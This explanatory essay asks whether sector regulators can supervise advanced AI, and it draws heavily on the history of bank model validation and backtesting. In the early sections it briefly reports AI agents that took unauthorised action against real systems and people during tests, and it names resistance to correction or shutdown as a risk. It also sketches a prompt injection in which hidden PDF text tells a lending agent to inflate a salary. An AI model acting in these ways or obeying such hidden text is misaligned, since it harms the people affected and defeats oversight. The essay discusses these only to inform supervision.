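# Can sector regulators build the technical capacity to supervise advanced AI?

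## What does it mean for a sector regulator to supervise advanced AI?

A sector regulator is a public body that oversees one industry, such as banking, medical devices or road vehicles. Most of these bodies are older than modern AI, and many governments left them to oversee it as it spread through their industries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that matter as markets or rule-makers but host no leading AI developer. Four in five of the public bodies it mapped had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. It is unclear whether such bodies can judge the technology for themselves or must rely on the claims of the companies that build and sell it.

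The hardest case is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train them are called frontier developers. Because the definition is relative, the models it covers keep changing. Some lawmakers prefer a fixed threshold. For example, a 2025 California statute applies the label to general-purpose "foundation" models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

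By late 2026 these models work as agents, taking actions through software and carrying out complex tasks with limited human supervision. The developer Anthropic sells ten agents for financial work, and National Mortgage News' *Anthropic launches bank-friendly AI agents, vendor alliances* lists underwriting loans and writing credit memos among their tasks. The same general ability also creates risks. Schwab and colleagues name meaningful help towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. In July 2026 two frontier developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, each published accounts of agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

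### Rules, supervision and enforcement

Making rules, supervising firms and enforcing the law are separate jobs, though in banking one agency often does all three. A rule binds every firm it covers, while supervision is the continuing examination of individual firms. A bank regulator employs examiners who inspect a bank, work out what risks it takes and require it to correct what it manages badly. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, compares examiners in *About Bank Supervision* to referees, who watch the game without playing in it. It says they are needed because no set of rules can anticipate every risk.

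US regulators must give each bank a full on-site examination at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for some smaller banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators*. They supplement it with monitoring, specialist examinations and regular reports. Much of this is informal. A bank can appeal a result it disputes, but often the bank and the examiner just discuss it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation*.

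Enforcement starts when the regulator uses the law against a firm. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision & Regulation* lists violations of laws and rules, as well as "unsafe or unsound practices", among the grounds for formal action. The second ground matters for new technology because it lets a supervisor act against conduct that no specific rule forbids.

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervision as the power to gather non-public information, combined with discretion over how to respond. A bank supervisor can read internal documents, interview staff at every level and examine new products before they go on sale. The supervisor can then raise concerns privately, demand changes or delay a product. Wills thinks this approach suits AI because detailed rules would soon be out of date. He also acknowledges drawbacks. Supervisors may use their discretion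 arbitrarily, firms may not know how to comply, and supervisors may grow too deferential to an industry that pays much better than the state does. That last concern looks especially serious for frontier AI, where the gaps in pay and expertise are stark.

### Many regulators or one authority

Under sectoral oversight, also called decentralised oversight, each regulator handles AI within its own industry. The alternative is a single AI authority that covers every industry.

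The United States mainly takes the sectoral approach. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress work through existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. The United Kingdom also relies on existing regulators and has no general AI statute. The European Union has a hybrid system. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole charge of the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities oversee most of the systems that companies build with them.

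These arrangements are still changing, Britain's most of all. In January 2026, two ministers asked regulators to publish plans by May, with guidance on how existing rules apply to AI in their remits (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*). By September, a government spokesperson had said nobody should assume the existing framework would always be sufficient (Business Quarter, 2026, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*), and a parliamentary committee had called for a single statutory oversight body. In October, the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). This power would fall outside the sectoral model.

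The EU has shifted the boundary between EU and national supervision. Under the amending text from the Council of the EU (2026), the AI Office alone supervises an AI system when the same corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. Exceptions apply where a sector already has its own supervisor, and companies outside the group that use such a system stay under national supervision.

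The main argument for sectoral oversight is that existing regulators know their industries. A bank examiner already knows what reckless lending looks like and has power over the bank, whereas a new AI authority would have to learn banking, medicine and transport from scratch. Chris Holmes, a member of the UK House of Lords, replies that many regulators who know their domain but not AI "in reality look like no competent regulator at all". That is partly a staffing problem, which money could fix, but money alone would not fix the problem Schwab and colleagues describe. A model acquires its dangerous capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. Because these capabilities can't be seen by examining any single application, a regulator that sees only its own industry's applications could do its job well and still miss them.

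### A bank's lending agent

In January 2026, for example, TD Bank Group began using its first AI agent on mortgage applications. According to American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, the agent reads identity documents, account statements and proof of income, extracts the relevant facts, checks for inconsistencies and writes a summary. A human credit adjudicator then decides on the application. The preparation used to take a person about 15 hours and now takes minutes.

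TD built its agent in-house, which most small banks cannot do. They are more likely to buy from a software vendor such as Abrigo, whose lending platform for community banks and credit unions runs on Amazon's cloud, according to a company announcement, Amazon's *Abrigo launches agentic AI platform*. So take a mid-sized bank that licenses a lending agent from a vendor, and suppose that the vendor built the agent on a frontier developer's model. The agent does what TD's does and also recommends a decision. A loan officer has the final say. In a typical arrangement, knowledge and control would divide roughly like this:

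| | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Applications, the agent's output, loan officers' decisions and, later, who defaults | Which loans the agent handles, how closely people check it, whether to keep it |
| Vendor | The agent's instructions and tools, and logs from client banks where contracts allow | Instructions, tools, choice of model |
| Developer | Training data, the model's internals, its own test results; little about the loans | The model, its built-in safeguards, the date an old version retires |
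| Bank's supervisor | Almost anything inside the bank, and the same at other banks; some of the vendor's work; little of the developer's | The bank's conduct and sometimes the vendor's; not the model |

The bank has real control over how the agent behaves, but it cannot look inside the model. TD makes its agent use fixed, rules-based tools for calculations such as turning a pay stub into a yearly income, tests the agent before launch and monitors its accuracy afterwards.

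Suppose the developer releases a new version, and the agent begins to understate the income of applicants who hold several part-time jobs. The bank might notice after some months that it is refusing more of them. The vendor could notice sooner if it compares results across its clients. The developer probably wouldn't notice, since its tests may not include such applicants. Only the supervisor has a right to look across all the banks, including those that use rival vendors, but it would have to think to check for the problem. Even then, it can only tell the bank to work around the fault or stop using the agent, and the repair is up to the vendor or the developer.

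Or suppose an applicant hides text in a PDF that tells the agent to report a higher salary. Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business raised this kind of attack when American Banker asked him about TD's project. He also warned that people who check an AI's work get bored and stop checking carefully. The bank can test for such tricks and keep a person in charge of the decision. But the weakness is in the model, so every other product built on it may have the same weakness.

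### Supervising use, guarding against attack, supervising developers

"Supervising AI" can mean any of several jobs, and a regulator could be good at one and hopeless at another.

One job is to supervise a firm's own use of AI, as with the lending agent. Bank supervisors already have authority over banks and expect them to have their models checked by people who did not build them. The job mainly requires examiners who can read a bank's test results, spot what is missing and ask for it.

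Protecting the sector from AI that outsiders use is a separate task. A bank with no AI of its own still has to withstand criminals who use AI to find flaws in its software or impersonate its customers. Examiners can't inspect these attackers, who may be running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that such models are difficult to control after release. It adds that finding vulnerabilities with AI protects key services only if someone can identify the affected systems and deploy fixes. For this task, a regulator needs early information about what new models can do, a record of which firms run the same software, and a fast way to warn them, whereas skill at interpreting a bank's test results helps very little.

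A regulator can also supervise the developer itself, checking what its models can do, how well it secures them, and how it uses them before releasing them to the public. This requires secure premises, a legal right of entry, and staff who can run or judge capability evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do, including harmful things). Wills proposes that the law bar companies from certain activities, such as training above a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, likewise want statutes to cover large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. Proposals for new AI authorities mostly concern this kind of supervision.

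A sector regulator does not have to do the last job itself, but it depends on whoever does. If nobody tells the bank supervisor that a new model is much better at breaking into payment systems, it will find out only when the banks do. The White House framework calls on Congress to ensure that national-security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models, but it does not make the same request for the sector regulators it otherwise relies on.

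### What technical capacity consists of

Technical capacity is what a regulator needs to judge a technical system for itself. It consists of people, tools, access, legal powers and the willingness to act, which are worth separating because a regulator can have most of them and still fail to supervise the system.

Most discussions of technical capacity start with staffing. In *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, published in The Regulatory Review, John Nay and Troy Paredes want agencies to hire computer scientists and AI researchers to work beside their lawyers. In their example, lawyers write questions about legal obligations, and engineers run large numbers of them through a model and score the answers. Both men work for an AI company, Norm Ai, and hope that in-house technologists will make regulators more comfortable changing rules to accommodate AI, but their argument for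 hiring people with these skills holds regardless.

Tools are anything that lets those people see more than a firm chooses to show them. For the lending agent, a supervisor could run the same set of invented loan files through twenty banks' agents and compare the results. Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, writing in UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), proposes systems that monitor AI behaviour continuously instead of occasional audits, and libraries of past failures so that an authority keeps what it has learned.

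Access means being able to examine the system and obtain information about it. TD declined to tell American Banker which model underpins its mortgage agent, but a bank examiner could ask the same question and expect an answer. Access is weaker further up the supply chain, at the companies that develop the models. The UK AI Security Institute has some of the best testers in any government, but the Commons committee found that it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, so it has no guaranteed access to new models before release.

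A regulator's legal powers determine whom it can compel. US bank regulators can also supervise companies that perform certain activities for banks under contract. That could well include the agent's vendor, but the developer is one step further removed because its contract is with the vendor. In the UK, financial authorities may directly oversee a "critical third party", an outside supplier on which many financial firms depend, once the Treasury designates it. A committee of MPs asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reported that the Treasury was still gathering evidence in April.

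Willingness to act is the hardest part to measure, and lists of regulatory capacity often omit it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) cites a taxonomy of technical AI governance that covers access, assessment, verification, security and operationalisation. A regulator could have all of these and still never issue an order. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives the example of Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that collapsed in 2023 and was rescued by its rival UBS. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had broad powers over the bank but never used the strongest of them.

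Strength in one part of supervision does not make up for weakness in another. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without the power to act on its findings. Many sector regulators have the opposite problem, because they have strong powers over firms but few staff who could judge whether an AI lending agent is sound.

### What would count as keeping pace

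Regulators work more slowly than AI developers. The model behind a US bank's lending agent may change more than once between full examinations of the bank. New institutions also take time to set up. EU member states had to name their national contact points for the AI Act by August 2025, but Marcelin reports that the Commission's list had eight of the 27 by March 2026. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, draws on finance to argue that AI companies need permanently assigned supervisors.

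Speed alone is a poor standard, though, since a regulator can be quick and wrong. A better one is whether its findings arrive while they can still change something, and that means something different for each job:

- For a firm's use of AI, the supervisor finds a serious fault and gets the firm to deal with it while the firm is still running the version that has the fault.
- For attacks from outside, firms get a usable warning, and time to act on it, before the new capability is in wide use among attackers.
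- For developers, a public body with the power to delay or restrict a model forms its own view of what the model can do before release, and before the developer relies on it heavily in-house. Sector regulators hear the result in time to prepare.

In each case the regulator must be able to reach the finding by its own judgement, rather than only repeat what the bank or the developer told it. An examiner does not have to retest every new version of every model. It is enough to establish that the bank retests the lending agent whenever the model changes, provided the examiner could tell a sound test from a poor one and would make the bank stop using the agent if the test were poor. The regulator must also be able to do this routinely. One good response to one alarming model, with staff borrowed for a month, would not be enough.

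## Why did bank supervisors come to require independent model validation?

Independent model validation is a check of a model by qualified people who did not build it and do not gain from its approval. Bank supervisors began to insist on something like it in the mid-1990s, when they agreed to let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. Capital is roughly the owners' money in a bank, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. A model that understates risk therefore leaves the bank with too little capital.

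Supervisors reached this agreement in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which then included central banks and supervisors from twelve countries. The Committee had set minimum capital standards in 1988, mainly for credit risk, the danger that borrowers fail to repay. As banks traded more, the Committee proposed in April 1993 that they hold extra capital for market risk, the danger that price changes cause losses on what a bank holds. Every bank would calculate this extra capital with the same formula.

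According to the Basel Committee's *An Internal Model-Based Approach to Market Risk Capital Requirements* (1995), the banks complained that the formula gave them no reason to measure risk better and too little credit for diversifying. They also said that their own models were far more accurate, and that they would have to calculate everything twice, once for themselves and once for the supervisor. The Committee took the point about incentives seriously because it did not want its rules to hold back good risk management.

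### The 1996 bargain

Most of the banks' models estimated value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. A trading desk with a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99% level should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred.

The Basel Committee tested the banks' models before agreeing to anything. In the second half of 1994 it gave fifteen banks the same portfolio of about 350 positions and asked each for its ten-day VaR at the 99% level. The answers differed widely, partly because there was confusion over how to enter the positions and banks handled options differently. After the Committee allowed for that, only a little over half of the answers were reasonably close together. Some banks used a few months of data to estimate how much prices move, while others used several years.

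The Committee could have refused at that point. Instead it fixed some of the settings that had caused the disagreement. Under the amendment that it adopted in January 1996, banks had to calculate VaR every day, at the 99% level, for a ten-day holding period, using at least a year of price history. Otherwise they could build the model as they liked. The capital requirement followed from a short formula:

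A bank's capital requirement for market risk is the larger of yesterday's value-at-risk (VaR) and *m* times the average VaR of the last 60 trading days, where *m* is at least 3.

Suppose a bank's one-day VaR has stood at $10 million for three months. The rules let the bank scale this to ten days by multiplying it by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which gives $31.6 million. Three times that is about $95 million of capital.

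Many banks thought a multiplier of 3 was too high, but the Basel Committee kept it as a margin for what the models missed. Its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) explains that extreme price moves happen more often than many models assume, and that past relationships between markets can break down abruptly. Supervisors could also set the multiplier higher for a bank with weak controls, and add up to 1 more if its model did badly in backtesting, which compares a model's past predictions with what then happened.

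In return, banks had to accept supervision of how they built and ran their models. In a 1996 debate, Charles Freeland of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, said that banks could use their models, but "as a quid pro quo we insist on higher standards of control" (Hellwig and Staub, 1996, *Panel Discussion*). He thought these standards were considerably more important than the numerical ones.

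Under the BIS text of the amendment, a bank needs its supervisor's explicit approval before it can use a model to calculate its capital requirement. It must have enough staff in trading, risk control and audit who understand the models. A risk control unit, independent of the traders and reporting directly to senior management, designs and runs the risk management system. Internal auditors review the whole system, including the unit's work, ideally at least once a year. Outside auditors or supervisors check that these reviews work, and they can see the model's specifications and parameters when they need to.

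In 1996, "independent" mainly meant independent of the traders, because a trader whose positions look safer than they are can take bigger ones. But the unit that designed the model also ran its backtests, and the amendment did not yet require a separate team to validate the model.

In return, banks got lower capital requirements. In December 1996 the Basel Committee (1996) reported estimates, based on the actual portfolios of several major banks, that internal models would generally produce a lower requirement than the standard method. It considered this appropriate because the models gave credit for diversification. At first, however good its model, a bank had to hold at least half the capital that the standard method required for specific risk, the risk that one security's price moves differently from the market as a whole. The Basel Committee's *Modification of the Basle Capital Accord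 of July 1988* (1997) removed that floor after further talks with banks.

The Committee had let banks choose between the two methods, but US agencies required any bank with significant market risk to use its own VaR model. Compliance with their final rule, published in the Federal Register (1996), became mandatory in January 1998. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, summarised the conditions for them. According to the OCC (1996), a bank needed a risk control unit independent of its trading unit and an independent review of its model at least once a year.

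### Could supervisors trust the banks' own checks?

Martin Hellwig, an economist who chaired the 1996 debate, doubted that the bargain could work as intended. If a model determines how much capital a bank must hold, the bank has a reason to build one that produces a low figure. It might keep two models, one for managing its risks and another for the regulator. Robert Gumerlock of Swiss Bank Corporation answered that the rules prevented this, because they tied the approved model to the bank's trading limits and daily risk management. He added that Barings, the British bank that a rogue trader had brought down in 1995, could not have passed the new tests because it had no independent risk control.

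Hellwig objected that the amendment relied on senior managers to listen to the risk control unit, even though supervisors would not need to impose a capital requirement if they trusted those managers. Hellwig wanted more distance between a bank's management and the people who develop its models, perhaps like that between a company and its outside auditor.

Supervisors were unlikely to be able to check every model themselves. Hellwig did not believe the Swiss Federal Banking Commission or the New York Fed could match the expertise of the largest banks, and Daniel Zuberbühler of the Commission agreed that recruiting was a serious problem. Werner Hermann of the Swiss National Bank thought this concern was exaggerated, because supervising a bank takes different skills from running one. But an outsider who visits occasionally will still know a model less well than the people who work with it every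 day. It therefore made sense for banks to employ their own critics and for supervisors to assess the quality of those critics' work.

That is close to what the amendment did. As Hellwig pointed out, it was most explicit about the procedures a bank must have around a model, and it did not define a good model. Hellwig thought this was probably wise, since nobody had a reliable standard for one. But the approach depended heavily on the quality of the procedures and on supervisors being willing to act when those procedures were poor.

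### Separating the checkers from the builders

Banks also used models outside trading. In 1997 the OCC issued guidance on credit scoring models, which turn facts about a loan applicant into a number that predicts whether the applicant will repay. In 2000 its bulletin *Model Validation* (OCC 2000-16) set out principles for computer models of every kind.

The OCC had seen several cases in which bankers relied on mistaken estimates of prices or exposures, or read too much into a model's results, with serious consequences for their bank's reputation and profits. In many more cases, a bank had misused a model and avoided a large loss only by luck. The OCC considered the use of statistical methods by untrained modellers one of the largest sources of error. It also warned that people can change a model to hide things. For example, a modest change to the assumed volatility of interest rates can make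 a trading loss disappear from the reports, and senior managers are unlikely to notice.

To organise the checking, the OCC divided a model into three components:

- the inputs, meaning data and assumptions;
- the processing, meaning the theory and the computer code that carries it out;
- the reports that turn the results into something a manager can use.

The OCC then named three procedures, any of which a bank might apply to each component: having someone independent review the logic, comparing the model with other models, or comparing its predictions with later events. For example, a model that values mortgages uses an assumption about how many borrowers will repay early when interest rates fall. The OCC wanted banks to compare that assumption with actual repayments every month. If borrowers keep reacting more strongly than the model assumes, the assumption is wrong, even if the code is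 correct.

Reports were reviewed separately because readers can misinterpret even a correct number. The OCC found that decision makers often mistook a model's risk estimate for the worst case, when the bank could plausibly lose more.

The bulletin also changed what independence meant. The 1996 standards had separated the model from the traders, whereas the OCC now wanted validators to be independent of the people who built the model. Best practice was for validators to document their tests before a bank used a model, and for internal auditors to confirm that no model had entered use without approval. But the OCC required validators to be independent of builders only "to the extent feasible". A small bank might employ only one person who understood its model, usually the person who had built it. At such a bank, senior managers were expected to formally approve the concept and key assumptions,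 and the modeller had to explain them in plain terms.

The OCC was stricter about models that banks buy. Many bankers assumed that a vendor's product needed no checking because it had "met the market test", but banks that checked often found material errors in the processing. The OCC expected the same principles to apply whether a bank built a model or bought it, and it told banks to ask vendors how they had built and validated their models. But it accepted that vendors would not reveal proprietary information. A bank that licenses an AI lending agent faces the same limit, and its vendor also relies on a second company for the underlying model.

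### From trading to lending

In 2004 the Basel Committee extended the arrangement to credit risk in a new framework, Basel II. Under its internal ratings-based approach, a bank that has its supervisor's permission estimates how likely each borrower is to default. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. The Committee's formulas turn those estimates into a capital requirement.

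This made the accuracy of banks' models matter more. In the 1996 debate, Zuberbühler had put market risk at only about a tenth of a big Swiss bank's capital requirement. He could accept internal models for market risk partly because trading was not usually a bank's core business, and said he would be sceptical of them for credit risk. Credit models are also harder to check against outcomes. A trading model produces a new prediction every trading day, so a year yields about 250 comparisons, while loans can take years to go bad and tend to do so together. Hellwig gave the example of Swiss bankruptcies in 1994 and 1995 that were partly a delayed effect of the property slump after interest rates peaked in 1990 and 1991. A bank that waits for results like these learns of its model's faults very late, so it has to rely more on people who can criticise the reasoning behind the model in advance.

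Supervisors made their validation requirements more explicit in the same period. The Basel Committee's *Market Risk Amendment* (2005) called for validation by "suitably qualified parties independent of the development process" when a bank first develops a model, whenever it changes the model significantly, and periodically. The Committee no longer accepted backtesting alone, so validators also had to test the model's assumptions and run it on hypothetical portfolios. The amendment still gave the risk control unit the jobs of designing and validating the model, so a bank that kept both jobs there had to assign them to different people within the unit.

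### What SR 11-7 added

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the Basel Committee acknowledged that the capital framework based on the 1996 amendment had not captured some key risks. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7. It replaced OCC 2000-16 and kept validation central but covered the whole life of a model, from design to retirement.

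The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) also covered far more models. It defines a model as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. The inputs can be partly or wholly expert judgement, as long as the output is a number. A spreadsheet that a loan department made for itself could therefore count, and the agencies singled out such tools as especially prone to problems.

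The agencies defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. Even a sound model can therefore be risky, for example when a bank applies it to a new product or when the market changes.

Their main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence:

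- **Incentives.** Validators should have no stake in whether the model passes. Separate reporting lines help, and so does pay that depends on how good and how critical their reviews are.
- **Competence.** They need the technical skill to take a model apart, and must know the business that uses it. They can learn from the developer but should not rely on the developer's account alone.
- **Influence.** They need explicit authority to challenge developers and users, and a boss senior enough to make sure that somebody fixes what they find.

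The emphasis on influence went well beyond the earlier guidance. A bank could have a separate, highly qualified validation team whose reports nobody read. The agencies therefore wanted independence judged "by actions and outcomes", and suggested looking for a pattern of cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. An examiner can ask for such cases. If a validation team has approved everything for five years, the models may be very good, but more likely the team is not challenging anyone.

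The agencies did not think that a model's users could provide independent validation. Users can offer useful criticism, but they tend to question results that hurt them and accept results that favor them. A lending department, for example, is unlikely to complain that a model approves too many loans. The agencies added that validation is an important check in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic and the available data may not fully reflect stressed conditions. They attributed the new guidance to several years of "supervisory and industry experience", and the need for validation in good times looks like one of the lessons of that experience.

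They also made the board of directors ultimately responsible for all of a bank's models. The board normally delegates the work to senior managers, who report back to it on significant model risk, and internal auditors check that the arrangement works. A bank should keep a firm-wide inventory that shows each model's purpose, the person responsible for it, the date of its last validation and any restrictions on its use. The inventory helps the bank see when several models share a doubtful assumption and may fail together. The bank should review each model at least once a year. If validators find serious faults, the bank should not use the model, except under very tight constraints, until the faults are fixed.

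Because a bank may never see the code of a model it buys, the agencies let it rely more on testing how outputs respond to changes in the inputs and on comparison with other models. The bank also had to track the model's performance on the bank's own customers and plan for the vendor ending support.

### How guidance came to bind

SR 11-7 was guidance, not a law or regulation. It repeatedly uses "should" and lets banks fit the details to their size and the models they use. Large banks still treated it as an obligation, mainly because their supervisors received it too. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is addressed to the officers in charge of supervision at the regional Reserve Banks, for use when they assess how banks manage their models. The OCC sent its *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011) to bank chief executives and all OCC examiners, and the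 head of its economists signed it.

An examiner can use this document to ask a bank for its model inventory, its validation reports, the names and qualifications of the validators, and a record of what happened to their findings. Whatever the document's legal status, the examiner can criticise a bank that lacks these in the examination report and come back to see whether it has improved. That criticism is backed by the power to act against unsafe or unsound practices, and the OCC had already warned in its 2000 bulletin that managing risks with unvalidated models was potentially one of these.

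Supervisors worked this way before 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, published an article on how banks should govern models and suggested what its examiners might review (FDIC 2005). Banks that used their own models to set capital also faced binding rules, because their capital regulations explicitly required validation. SR 11-7 extended similar expectations to models not used for capital, and to banks that had never sought permission to use their own capital models.

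A year after SR 11-7 was released, the trade magazine *Analytics* (2012) called it a mandate and a regulation. The US agencies have since softened their position. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) superseded SR 11-7 in April 2026, and in the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the agencies state that non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism.

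### Adoption outside the United States

Other countries wrote similar guidance, according to *SR 11-7*, a guide from the software vendor MathWorks. The European Union put its requirements for capital models into law. A bank that uses an internal model for market risk must have a risk control unit that is independent of its traders and responsible for initial and ongoing validation (Better Regulation, 2019).

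The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published Britain's version, supervisory statement SS1/23, in May 2023. It took effect on 17 May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. Like SR 11-7, it covers all of a bank's models, and it has a separate principle on independent validation. The regulator also expects each bank to name a senior manager responsible for model risk.

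Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods.

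## How can a supervisor check a model it did not build, and do the checks work?

A bank's own validators do most of the checking on its models, so its supervisor needs a way to tell whether that checking is good. For trading models, the supervisor can count the days on which the bank lost more than its value at risk (VaR), without knowing how the model works.

### The 1996 backtesting rule

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) turned this count into a rule. Each day the bank compares its one-day VaR at the 99% level with its trading result, and a loss larger than the VaR counts as an exception. Every quarter the bank adds up the exceptions from the previous twelve months, or about 250 trading days. The capital requirement uses a ten-day VaR, but the test uses single days because a large trading portfolio changes too much in ten days for a ten-day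 comparison to mean much.

If the model is correct, each day has a 1% chance of producing an exception, and a year should bring 2.5 of them on average. The actual number depends on luck. Assuming that one day's result does not affect the next, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions follows the binomial formula:

P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

Here C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. The most likely number of exceptions is two, which has a 25.7% chance. The chances of zero to four exceptions add up to 89.2%, so a correct model has five or more in about one year out of nine. It has ten or more in about 0.03% of years.

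The Committee used these probabilities to draw three zones. The yellow zone begins at the number of exceptions where the running total of probabilities first passes 95%, and the red zone begins where it reaches 99.99%. Each zone has its own effect on the multiplier in the capital formula, which is normally 3:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 |
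| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 |

The increases are meant to raise the bank's capital to the level a correct model would have produced. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days. If trading results follow the normal distribution, the loss at the 99% level is about 1.14 times the loss at the 98% level, so the multiplier of 3 has to rise to about 3.4. Extreme losses are more common in real markets than under the normal distribution, and the Committee allowed for this when it chose the increases.

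In the yellow zone, the supervisor should normally apply the increase unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is automatic, and the bank must start improving the model immediately. The Committee allowed for one very rare excuse, a sudden change in the markets that causes many exceptions for the same reason. In the worst cases, a supervisor can stop the bank from using the model to calculate its capital requirement.

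### How much the count can miss

Suppose a supervisor rejected every model that had seven or more exceptions in a year. A model that covers only 97% of days would average 7.5 exceptions, yet it would still pass 37.5% of the time. Rejecting models at five exceptions would let this model through only 12.8% of the time, but it would also throw out 10.8% of correct models. No single threshold avoids both errors, which is why the Committee settled on zones. Its probabilities imply that models of different quality would end up in them as follows:

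| Days the model really covers | Average exceptions a year | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The test catches a terrible model quickly but is slow to catch a mediocre one. For example, a model with 98% coverage produces twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it still gets a green result in 44% of years.

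A gap of one or two percentage points in coverage can save a bank a lot of capital. If results are normally distributed, covering 99% of days takes a VaR of 2.33 standard deviations, while covering 97% takes only 1.88. A bank whose one-day VaR should be $10 million needs about $95 million of capital. If its model covered only 97% of days, it would report a VaR of about $8.1 million and need about $77 million. If the bank then has seven exceptions, its multiplier rises to 3.65 and its requirement to about $93 million. A bank that understates its risk and gets caught therefore ends up with roughly the requirement it should have had all along, after up to a year of holding less capital, so the higher multiplier corrects the understatement more than it punishes the bank.

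The arithmetic also assumes that exceptions are independent, but in a crisis they cluster. Trading results can mislead too. Fees from selling products can hide a loss that the model should have predicted, and losses on positions opened and closed within the day can cause an exception that the model was never meant to cover. The Committee therefore urged banks to run the test on both their actual results and the results they would have had if the previous evening's positions had stayed the same. The Committee's current *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* requires banks to do both and use the higher count of exceptions. The zones have the same boundaries as in 1996, but the multiplier now runs from 1.5 to 2 because the capital formula has changed.

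### Why the rule needed few experts

Backtesting was weak, but it suited supervisors with few specialists. An examiner could apply the rule with a list of daily VaR figures, a list of daily results and a one-page table. New results arrived every day, and errors could raise the bank's capital requirement. In the yellow zone, the burden of proof was on the bank, so the supervisor did not need the expertise to prove that a model was bad.

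Running the test did not require understanding how the model worked, but interpreting a poor result did. The Basel Committee listed possible causes of an exception. An overseas office might be reporting its positions incorrectly, or the computer might be dividing by 250 instead of 225. The model might treat some instruments too crudely. Or the model might be fine, and the markets had an unusual day. A coding error calls for a different response from bad luck, but a supervisor cannot tell them apart from the number of exceptions alone.

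Loans produce far fewer events to count. If a bank lends to 1,000 companies and its model puts each one's chance of defaulting within a year at 0.1%, the bank should expect one default a year. If the true chance is twice as high, it should expect two, but it would still see one or none in about two years out of five. The bank would need many years of data to notice the error, so supervisors relied on other checks for lending models, which need more judgement.

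### Approval, test portfolios, benchmarks and visits

Supervisors have the most leverage before a bank starts using a model, because they can withhold permission. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how this worked in Germany after Basel II took effect in 2007. A bank first submitted a plan listing its loan portfolios and the date each would move to the bank's own models, all within five years. It had to show that it had already used each model internally for at least three years. Supervisors then examined the models roughly in the order banks applied, and held back those with too little data or unsatisfactory results.

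Once the supervisor approved a model, the bank had to use it permanently for every loan in that portfolio, so it could not apply the model only to loans for which it gave favorable estimates. The bank had to validate the model each year and adjust it if its predictions did not match actual defaults. Loan officers could override an estimate that looked unreasonable, but if they did so too often, the supervisor might ask for a revised model.

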